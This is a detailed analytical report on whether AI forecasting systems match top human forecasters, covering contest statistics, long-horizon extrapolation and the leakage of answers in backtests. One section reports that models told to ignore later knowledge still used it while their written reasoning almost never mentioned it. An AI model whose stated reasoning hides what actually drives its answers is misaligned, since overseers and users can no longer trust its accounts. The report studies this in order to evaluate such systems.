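p/r if the event happens, (1 − p)/(1 − r) if it doesn't.

The logarithm of this factor equals the trader's advantage over the market price in log score. If the trader bets this way every time, the final balance before fees is the likelihood ratio between the trader's forecasts and the market's.

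A trader with no advantage has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20. By that standard, growth of 6% is almost no evidence of skill. A careful trader would bet much less than the formula recommends, so a small profit doesn't show a lack of skill either.

Summer multiplied his money by about 55,000, but that figure greatly exaggerates the evidence for his skill, because he came to attention only after making the money. Developers whose bots lost money have no reason to tell a newspaper. If somebody had named him beforehand, the gain would be overwhelming evidence, since a trader with no advantage would have at most a one-in-55,000 chance of doing it. The Hindustan Times ranks his return as the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. If a million people with no skill all gambled aggressively enough, about 18 of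 them could do as well. Far fewer people bet like that, so skill quite likely played a part.

It is also unclear what the skill was. A trader can profit by reacting to news a minute before everyone else, by finding neglected markets, or by sizing bets well. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells software for auditing AI systems, ran a contest in which 56 bots bet on 103 football matches at the World Cup. Its press release reports that 68% of the bots would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. Their profits therefore depended heavily on bet sizing, which is separate from forecast accuracy. In Summer's case, a person was also choosing what to do with the AI tools, and Preseen's own bot did not make the top five of the summer Cup.

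Finally, trading profits measure success against market prices, which superforecasters also beat. On the 57 resolved questions from 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 lower than the market's. A bot could therefore make steady profits and still be a worse forecaster than the panel. Profits would be better evidence if developers opened audited accounts, named them before trading began, and published every forecast with its time and price, but a certifier could then score the forecasts directly.

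### What the results support

The three contests support, at most, the claim that the best bots are not much worse than top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The precision-weighted average of the two 2026 FutureEval seasons is −1.0 points, with a 95% interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. At the one-sided 5% level, this rules out a human lead of more than about 3.6 points, which on a yes-or-no question means 3.5% less probability on the actual outcome. The teams' members may have changed between the seasons, so the figure describes the best ten bots at the time, not a fixed product. On this evidence, a certifier could have certified non-inferiority with a margin of four points set in advance, but not with a margin of two.

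None of the results establishes superiority. On ForecastBench's market questions, the 95% interval for Cassi's advantage in Brier score runs from about −0.02 to 0.03. That range includes both the foundation's required margin of 0.01 and a deficit of the same size. Astral Codex Ten wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top humans at traditional questions. "Equal" is fair if it allows for a small gap in either direction, but the evidence for "beat" comes mostly from the Cup.

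The contests are also less independent than they look. Cassi, for example, competes in both ForecastBench and FutureEval, and many of the leading systems combine language models from the same few companies. If all these models share a weakness, such as poor judgment about wars, and one year's questions don't expose it, all three results could overstate the systems' skill.

ForecastBench and FutureEval compare AI systems with different groups of selected human forecasters and use different scoring rules, yet both went from a clear human lead in 2025 to no detectable lead in 2026. The change is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one benchmark's design. But neither has yet compared AI systems on the same questions with superforecasters who work in their usual teams and update their forecasts as they normally do.

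## Whether an advantage on quick questions lasts at longer horizons

The foundation needs forecasts for ten to fifteen years ahead, but the public contests cover only months. Even if an AI system had clearly won those contests, concluding that it would also beat the best humans at forecasting to 2040 would require three assumptions. The first is that long forecasts require the same skills as short ones. The second is that the AI's errors and the humans' errors grow with time in much the same way. The third is that the world will keep working roughly as it did when the forecasters built their records.

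### How a lead can change with time

A forecaster who is accurate over short horizons can still be poor at extending those forecasts to longer ones. Suppose the AI system and the human panel both correctly give an event a 10% chance in the next five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A panel that raises its forecast only to 20% has an expected Brier score 0.044 worse than a system that forecasts 41%. A five-year contest could not have revealed this difference, because their five-year forecasts were the same. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, found that most forecasters who started at 10% or more for five years raised their 10- and 25-year forecasts by less than a constant risk would require.

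Errors that look negligible at short range can also grow. If an event has a probability f each year, and the years are independent, its probability within T years is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>T</sup>.

Suppose the true annual risk is 1%, the system estimates it correctly, and the panel estimates it at 2%. The last column of the table gives the number of independent questions that a one-sided 5% test needs for 80% power.

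| Horizon | True chance | Panel's forecast | System's expected lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 2,450 |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 18.3% | 0.0076 | 280 |
| 25 years | 22.2% | 39.7% | 0.030 | 140 |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 86.7% | 0.054 | 105 |

So a certifier who finds no difference on quick questions can't conclude that there would be none on slow ones.

Some advantages shrink at longer horizons. A system that checks the news every hour may have a better estimate of this month's infection rate than a panel of human forecasters. That helps a lot in forecasting next month's rate but hardly at all in forecasting the rate in 2040.

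Some people doubt that anyone can have a lead at long range. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that longer horizons add more conditional steps to a forecast, until the answers resemble an opinion poll. That fairly describes forecasts that depend on one particular chain of events, but some outcomes can come about in many ways. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, commenting on the 25-year forecasts, gave the effect of economic development on democratisation as an example of something that is easier to forecast at long range than at short range.

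Assumptions about whether the world will change fundamentally are the hardest to check, because such changes are rare within the few months a contest lasts.

### The same quantity at four horizons

A certifier can at least measure how the lead changes over the first few years. The certifier chooses a quantity with a reliable published series, such as hospital admissions for flu, and in January 2027 asks both forecasters to predict its value 1, 3, 12 and 36 months later. The certifier does this for many quantities and averages the paired score differences at each horizon. Because the quantities are the same at every horizon, a change in the lead can't come from a change of subject, as it could if the short questions were about elections and the long ones about disease. Metaculus has run a similar tournament for human forecasters, which asked for the values of 30 data series 1, 3, 10, 30 and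 100 years ahead.

The questions should ask whether a quantity will be above a threshold on a given date, not whether an event will have happened by then. Dramatic events seldom happen within a month, so both forecasters would say nearly 0% at that horizon and score alike. The system's lead would then seem to grow with the horizon only because the questions became less one-sided. The threshold for each horizon should be one that past data put at about even odds.

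The simplest way to extend the results is to fit a straight line to the lead as a function of the logarithm of the horizon, which treats the step from 12 to 36 months as being as long as the step from 1 to 3. If the average lead at each of the four steps has a standard error s, and the four errors are independent, the line's standard error at a horizon of h months is

s × √[1/4 + (ln h − 1.79)²/7.38],

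where 1.79 is the average logarithm of the four horizons and 7.38 is the sum of their squared distances from it.

Suppose the system leads by 0.030, 0.028, 0.026 and 0.024 at the four steps, and s is 0.005. That precision requires 1,600 independent quantities if the odds are even and the forecasts are 20 points apart. The line then predicts a lead of 0.022 at ten years, with a standard error of 0.0061. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.012, so the system appears to exceed the foundation's margin of 0.01 seven years before any ten-year question resolves.

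This is too optimistic. The standard error rises only from 0.0041 at three years to 0.0061 at ten because the formula takes for granted that the line stays straight. Suppose instead that beyond 36 months the true lead drifts away from the line, by a typical amount τ each time the horizon triples. The variance then increases by

τ² × ln(h/36)/ln 3.

If τ is 0.01, the standard error at ten years doubles to 0.012 and the lower limit falls to 0.002. The system still counts as better than the panel, but no longer by the required margin. If τ is 0.02, the lower limit is −0.014, and the certifier can't tell whether the system or the panel is better. The four steps contain almost no information about τ. The certifier has to estimate it from forecasters whose long-range questions have already resolved, and there are very few such forecasters.

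### Old forecasts

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, even though people have been making them for decades. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser, explains why. Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 said that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise, but nobody collected exactly the data needed to score them. To check a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over, researchers found two sources, but these disagreed substantially and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

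The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. In most cases there was no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so a high success rate could mean that the forecasts were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises ever checked the results.

He commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts and decided that it too supported no major conclusions, partly because of how it scored them. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

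A certifier can avoid most of these problems by writing better questions. For questions without a reliable data source, such as the one about colds, Muehlhauser suggests naming the judges in advance. He cites a Metaculus question about cold-fusion technologies. Two named people were to settle it, and three named physicists would decide if those two disagreed.

The review also contains two pieces of evidence on whether a lead lasts, and they conflict. One comes from Expert Political Judgment, Philip Tetlock's project before the Good Judgment Project. On questions one or two years ahead, specialists had a calibration error of 0.023 and a discrimination score of 0.027, compared with 0.024 and 0.023 for non-specialists. On longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead, specialists had 0.026 and 0.021, and non-specialists had 0.020 and 0.021. By Murphy's formula for the Brier score, the specialists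 were ahead by about 0.005 on the short questions and behind by about 0.006 on the longer ones, provided both groups faced similar base rates. The differences are small and reported without error bars, but the specialists' lead may well have become a deficit within five years.

The other piece of evidence is an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project. It measures discrimination by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had been given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than guessing. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125, so their lead grew with the horizon. But only questions open for more than a year can have forecasts from 375 days before closing, so the two ends of the chart cover partly different questions.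 Most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock's earlier project also included some questions that took much longer to resolve. In 1988 and 1997 he asked forecasters how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to 40 national borders through secession, war or negotiation. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, including four specialists in proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists. They all spent about a minute on each country.

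The last of these questions became resolvable in 2022. The table shows the average Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues report. The base-rate columns give the score for always forecasting the frequency at which the events actually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
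|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were ahead at every horizon. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Their lead grew from 0.01 to 0.03, but part of that growth must come from the change in base rate, because only 2% of the questions came true within five years and 12% within 25. Their lead also grows when measured by AUC, which depends less on the base rate. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that the specialists' AUC falls only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' falls from 0.93 to 0.89.

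On borders, the specialists had no lead at any horizon. Both groups beat the base rate, but discrimination fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Treisman's explanation is that specialist knowledge helps when causes are regular but not obvious. Nuclear programmes have a few well-defined requirements, but borders change for many different local reasons.

This is the best available evidence that a lead can last for decades, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Judging by the two groups' average forecasts, these three countries account for roughly 0.018 of the specialists' 25-year lead of about 0.03. The significance test (p < 0.001) treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent, but many of these are the same country at different horizons.

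Tetlock and colleagues tried to find out how much luck was involved by rescoring the forecasts as if events had turned out differently. If Iran had tested a bomb, the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger, since they had given this a 52% chance and the generalists 46%. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, the lead would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02 but would still have been significant. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance.

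They then project the scores further ahead by fitting the curve

1/[1 + (t/α)<sup>−β</sup>],

where t is the horizon in years and the data determine α and β. On this projection the specialists in proliferation still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a hundred years, while both groups of border forecasters sink to that level soon after 50. The projection is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who had simply said 0% for every country would have scored 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions, far better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The curve also approaches a Brier score of 1, which is the score of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who runs out of information can state the base rate and will do no worse than about 0.25.

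For the foundation, the main gap in this study is that it tests no horizon shorter than five years. The results suggest that a lead at five years may last to 25, but a certifier in 2026 has only leads measured over a few months. The forecasters were also all human, and Astral Codex Ten lists the long-range accuracy of AI systems as an open question.

### When good and bad forecasters agree

Even if skill carries over to long horizons, knowing who is skilled helps only if skilled forecasters give different answers from everyone else. In 1997 Tetlock also asked proliferation specialists and generalists for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists said 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the generalists said 13% and 18%. But the two groups nearly agreed at longer horizons, giving 29% and 30% for 50 years, and 40% and 42% for a hundred.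 The specialists' better record therefore doesn't help in choosing a forecast for 2097.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar connection in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity, with horizons up to the end of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants' accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

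This result shows that the more accurate participants didn't share a view of the long run that others could adopt. It doesn't show that short-run skill fails to carry over, since nobody knows the outcomes for 2100. Even the lack of a shared view is uncertain, because accuracy measured on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero. There was also little skill to separate the participants. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, and the typical individual was less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

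A long-range contest should therefore include both rules as entrants. If a system beats the panel but loses to a straight-line extrapolation of the trend, it isn't worth paying for, even though it has won the foundation's contest.

### The misses on AI progress

Strong forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, which makes AI a useful test of whether a good record in some subjects carries over to another. The tournament's questions covered the three AI benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). They also covered the year an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

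| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One reading is that this was a single miss. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about one in 500 by the experts'. But they all depended on how fast language models improved. If the four could only happen together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3% by the superforecasters' estimates and 8.6% by the experts'. Giving 2.3% to something that happens is a bad miss, but good forecasters should have a few. Some of the experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted take this view. They treat the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one large correlated error and expect forecasters to do better on AI from now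 on.

The other reading is that superforecasters' usual method fails on this subject. They typically start from a historical base rate and adjust it a little for present circumstances, which may work badly where a simple theory predicts rapid change. One example of such a theory is the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it.

The tournament's climate questions give this reading some support. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Superforecasters predicted slower technical change than experts did on both AI and climate. Their caution made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more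 accurate on climate, which suggests a general habit more than a mistaken belief about AI.

The timing of the misses also favours the second reading. People forecasting in 2022 could all have made the same mistake, but those forecasting in 2026 had seen the earlier results and could have adjusted. Yet Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In its latest example, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a famous set of mathematical problems) that year. A list of failures is a biased sample because it omits the times when a 5% event didn't happen. A fair test would score every forecast about AI that a named group made, year by year.

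The two explanations for the misses call for different certificates. If the misses were one piece of bad luck, the certifier can include AI among the subjects and count the AI questions as one large cluster. If the method fails on AI, the certifier should exclude AI, which is easy for questions that resolve in three months but much harder for those that resolve in 2040. For example, whether colds become half as common by then may depend on how much AI speeds up vaccine development, so a forecaster with an excellent record on public health could still misjudge colds by misjudging AI.

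Developers may not be able to correct the problem with instructions. Alexander asked staff at the Forecasting Research Institute whether one could tell an AI forecaster to assume that AI will progress quickly. They said the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. But the participants also made those forecasts in 2022, so another miss in 2030 might come from the same error as the first. New forecasts from the same people after each surprise would better distinguish the two interpretations.

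## Testing forecasters on the past

A *backtest* poses questions whose outcomes the tester already knows but the forecaster is meant not to know. For example, a forecaster who had learned nothing since 1996 could answer a thirty-year question today and be scored immediately. No living person qualifies, but a language model gets most of its knowledge from text that its developers collected up to a certain date, and they could in principle choose a date long ago. With a reliable backtest, the foundation could learn this year how well an AI system forecasts ten to fifteen years ahead, without extrapolating from questions that resolve quickly.

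To run a backtest, the tester fixes the date on which the forecaster's knowledge ends, freezes the searchable documents as they stood on that date, writes questions that somebody could have asked then, collects the forecasts, and scores them. *Leakage* is information about the outcomes that reaches the forecaster, and a little is enough to spoil the result. Suppose the AI system and the human panel would each average a Brier score of 0.15 without leakage. If the system learns the answer to one question in fifteen through leakage, its average falls by 0.01, the whole margin the foundation asked for.

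### Where a model's knowledge ends

A language model may know about events after the published cutoff date for its training text, so asking about those events may not test its forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that a model knows nothing later. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and by default it denied knowing about later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. The researchers acknowledge that it could have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing such a visit in October.

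Text added to a model's instructions after training can also reveal later events. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude, whose training text ended in November 2024, reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

A model's release date is a much safer limit, as long as nobody updates those instructions. But a test on events after the release date can't cover a longer period than a live contest that began the same day. For a system released in July 2026, either could cover only five months by December.

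### Telling a model to forget

No leading model has training data that ends in 1996, so some researchers use a modern model and tell it to ignore everything after a chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works by giving nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers. The rest had resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the models had followed this instruction, they should have done about equally well on both groups.

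Without the instruction, the models were far more accurate on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of that gap. It removed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the outcomes of elections and wars appear so often in training text. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%, and its explanation cited ratification by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments.

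The newer questions don't seem to have been much harder for the Metaculus crowd, whose early forecasts scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. A comparison of two models also points to leakage. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text stopped in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent to be covered by either model's training text, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

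Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98% of the answers contained no reference to later events, but the gap in Brier score was still 0.097 for models trained specifically to reason and 0.067 for the others, both several times the foundation's margin. A certifier can't subtract the gap, because it ranged from 0.010 on business questions to 0.111 on geopolitical ones and would probably differ for the next model. Removing the knowledge from the model might work better, but Li and colleagues tested only instructions.

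### The same economy in 2008 and 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a check for economic forecasts that doesn't require scoring them. They gave a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation as of May 2005 and asked for the interest rate a year later. Then they gave it the same three numbers but said the date was February 2030. Both times they told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. If the model follows this instruction, the two forecasts should be the same.

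Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they asked each version 100 times and compared the two sets of forecasts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max |F<sub>real</sub>(z) − F<sub>fake</sub>(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of forecasts no greater than z. To see how large D could be by chance, they shuffled the forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times. They repeated all this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with three models and forecasts of all three quantities. Even after a Bonferroni correction, every model failed on every quantity.

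The forecasts differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008 the interest rate was 1%, growth 0.8% and inflation 3.7%. The models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession when given the real date, but gave more weight to inflation and made higher forecasts when given the date 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for 2008 often mentioned no forbidden event and would have looked sound without the second forecast for comparison.

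Failing this test doesn't prove that a model knew the outcomes. For the 2008 forecasts, the models were supposed to ignore everything after November 2005, but some mentioned the rate cuts and financial stress between then and the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev found few explicit references to anything later. A model might also treat 2030 differently for reasons unrelated to leakage. When Eliseev and Seleznev varied the future date, the forecasts changed somewhat, though usually much less than they did between the real date and a future one. Passing doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage either, since leaked knowledge could affect both forecasts equally.

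They also describe a bias that would remain without any leakage. When a model is tested on questions about 2008, its training data includes detailed accounts of the policies and arguments of the time. A year after its release, the model will have much less information about current conditions, unless a search tool provides it. A backtest can therefore overstate how well a system will do in use.

### Freezing the documents

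Most forecasting systems search for news, so the tester has to restrict the search as well. The date limits in ordinary search engines are unreliable because publishers update old pages without changing the date, or show current headlines beside an old article. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a commercial search service, where a query about a company's share price with a cutoff date of 21 July 2024 returned the price on 23 July 2025.

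Search rankings may reflect later events even if every page is really old. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even an inconclusive hint like this can matter a lot for rare events. If a hint is five times as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it isn't, it should raise a forecast of 2% to about 9%.

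Some testers filter out pages that mention later events. The filter misses subtle leaks, and it can remove pages whose original versions would have misled the forecaster. It's safer to search an archive saved at the time, using either an older language model or a method that only counts words. That makes the search worse, so the backtest may understate how good the system is.

Tests on past events should also use figures as they stood at the forecast date, before any later revisions. Enron, for example, drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases don't keep the original figures. Eliseev and Seleznev cite a Federal Reserve study that found that language models recall a mixture of earlier and later versions of US growth figures.

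### Writing questions without hindsight

Suppose a tester in 2025 asks a forecaster to predict, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. The tester can score the answer because she has already died. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health.

This problem gets worse with longer horizons. If a question about whether something will happen by 2040 has already resolved, the event has nearly always happened, so a forecaster who recognises the backtest can say 100%. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset gave away their answers like this, and at least 10% in another. One in fifteen could be enough to produce the foundation's whole margin, and the second dataset exceeds that share. Testers can fix this by using only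 questions for which they could have confirmed any of the possible answers by now.

Questions that a tester writes afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because news is mostly about things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, and the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on multiple-choice questions from this dataset and gave it no documents. It can't have known about the events, but it chose correctly among four options up to 80% of the time, presumably because it had learned how the questions were written.

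Some questions are also missing from these tests. Newspapers write less about a company after it closes, so few questions ask about its later revenue, even though forecasters could reasonably have been asked about it a year earlier. A tester can avoid both biases by using questions that people wrote at the time, or by applying one template to every company or country on a list from the knowledge date, including those that later disappeared.

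### Scoring a single past

Backtesting removes the wait for outcomes, but many of the questions can still depend on the same event. In September 2024, many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the US presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both results, while one who assumed a winner had a good chance of beating everyone. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin flip that makes every event in a set two-thirds likely or every event one-third likely. The honest forecast of 50% has an expected log score of 0.69 either way, where lower is better. Betting on one side of the coin gives an expected score of 0.64 if the bet is right and 0.87 if it is wrong, so in a contest with many questions and gamblers on both sides, a gambler nearly always wins.

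They recommend testing on several separate periods. At the correlation of 0.02 used in the earlier illustration, it takes at least 28 periods to provide as much information as 1,400 independent questions. For ten-year questions, those periods would span 280 years, so the first would have to begin in 1746.

Errors in resolution also distort the scores, especially if software resolves the questions. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% in one dataset. If a share η of the outcomes is wrong, and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, forecasters can improve their log score by never going below

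2η/(1 + 2η)

or above one minus that. With 2% of outcomes wrong, the limits are 3.8% and 96.2%, so the log score no longer rewards complete honesty.

### Two claims of parity

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, announced a forecasting system called 539 under the title *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. On 177 past questions, the system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952. The developers had recalibrated the system's forecasts but not the crowd's.

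The lead of 0.0018 was tiny. If the two forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, confirming it would take about 7,100 questions of this difficulty, and leaked answers to just four of the 177 questions could have produced it. Answers could leak through both the system's search tool and its underlying model, GPT-4o. Its developers used the imperfect remedy described above, filtering out articles that obviously came from after the forecast date. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, objected that GPT-4o had some knowledge of events after its stated cutoff. An informal attempt to replicate the result failed. That doesn't prove that leakage produced the original score, since luck could easily have done so too, but there was very little evidence that the system was superhuman.

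In November 2025, Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater made the more careful claim that their AIA Forecaster performed on par with superforecasters. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, it scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.15). The superforecasters were slightly ahead on the 76 questions that came from prediction markets.

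Recalibration mattered here as well. The last step of the system replaces each forecast p with

p<sup>a</sup>/[p<sup>a</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>a</sup>], where a = √3.

This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. Without the formula, the system's best score was 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters'. But Alur and colleagues also applied the formula to the human forecasts and report that the system still scored better, even at the value of a that gave the superforecasters their best score.

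They also measured leakage, using a language model to flag search results that revealed later events. When they checked 502 cases by hand, the model had caught 16 real leaks, missed nine and raised 65 false alarms. They estimate from this that about 1.65% of all search results leaked something. Removing everything the model had flagged raised the score of a simpler version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Setting the forecasts on the most heavily flagged questions to 50% raised it to 0.1166.

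These changes are small compared with the system's lead of 0.0034. But the check looked for explicit signs of later knowledge, so it would mostly miss leaks through search rankings or training text. The underlying model, OpenAI's o3, came out in April 2025, after some of the questions had resolved, so we have to rely on its stated training cutoff to rule out that it was trained on those outcomes.

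The amount of leakage also varied a lot between models. On a second set of questions, a version of the system built on OpenAI's OSS-120b scored 0.1076 and seemed to beat market prices, which scored 0.1106. The researchers then found leaks in 17% of its news searches, affecting 57% of the questions, and called the result a mirage.

In August 2025 they ran the small live test mentioned earlier, which rules out leakage. The system forecast open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within 11 days of the first forecasts. It scored 0.1002, slightly better than the market price's 0.1111, but with only 64 questions the difference could be luck. On the second set of past questions, the market had been ahead by 0.015. The live test shows that the system can make decent forecasts without leaked answers, but it doesn't confirm parity with superforecasters, because none took part.

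### Models that stop in 1913

Neither claim concerns ten-year horizons, because models such as GPT-4o and o3 were trained on text about the past decade. Testing longer horizons requires a model trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish historical models, describe several such models. The table gives their size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

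| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Longest horizon testable in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiMaGPT (12 models) | 2011 to 2022 | About 0.1 billion | 15 years |
| ChronoGPT and similar yearly series | 1999 to 2024 | Up to 4 billion | 27 years |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 96 years |
| Ranke-4B (several models) | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 113 years |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 113 years |

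Luo and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, tested its general ability and whether its knowledge stops at its cutoff. On a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and Talkie-1930 got 56%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model smaller than either, got 77%. The comparison is a little unfair to the first two because the questions use modern language.

For the cutoff, they took 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable each model found a description of the event:

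surprise = −ln(P)/(ln 2 × length in bytes),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the text. Models trained on old text were more surprised by events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat over time. So the cutoffs hold on average, but single facts still get through. Talkie-1930 correctly named the US president in 1936, and another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Neither the science questions nor the surprise measure asks a model for the probability of a future event, so these scores don't show how well it forecasts.

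Modern knowledge can also leak in when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they usually use examples written by modern people or AI systems. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in passages published before 1913.

The archives are also limited. TypewriterLM learned from 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 98% of them from a single collection of digitised library books. A forecaster in 1913 would have relied heavily on newspapers and recent statistics. Archives in other languages can be far smaller. The Polish corpus contains only 3.1 billion words. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, models with dated knowledge are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading modern ones. If one of them forecast badly, the certifier couldn't tell whether the cause was the horizon, the archive or the model's size. Even if it forecast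 well, that wouldn't certify FutureSearch's system, which is a different product with modern search tools.

Human forecasts are the hardest part of the comparison to obtain. Every living superforecaster knows about the world wars, and asking people to ignore that knowledge would probably work no better than asking models to. People alive in 1913 rarely wrote down probabilities. Researchers could still use historical models to measure how quickly a machine's accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, but without human forecasts they can't measure how its lead over people changes.

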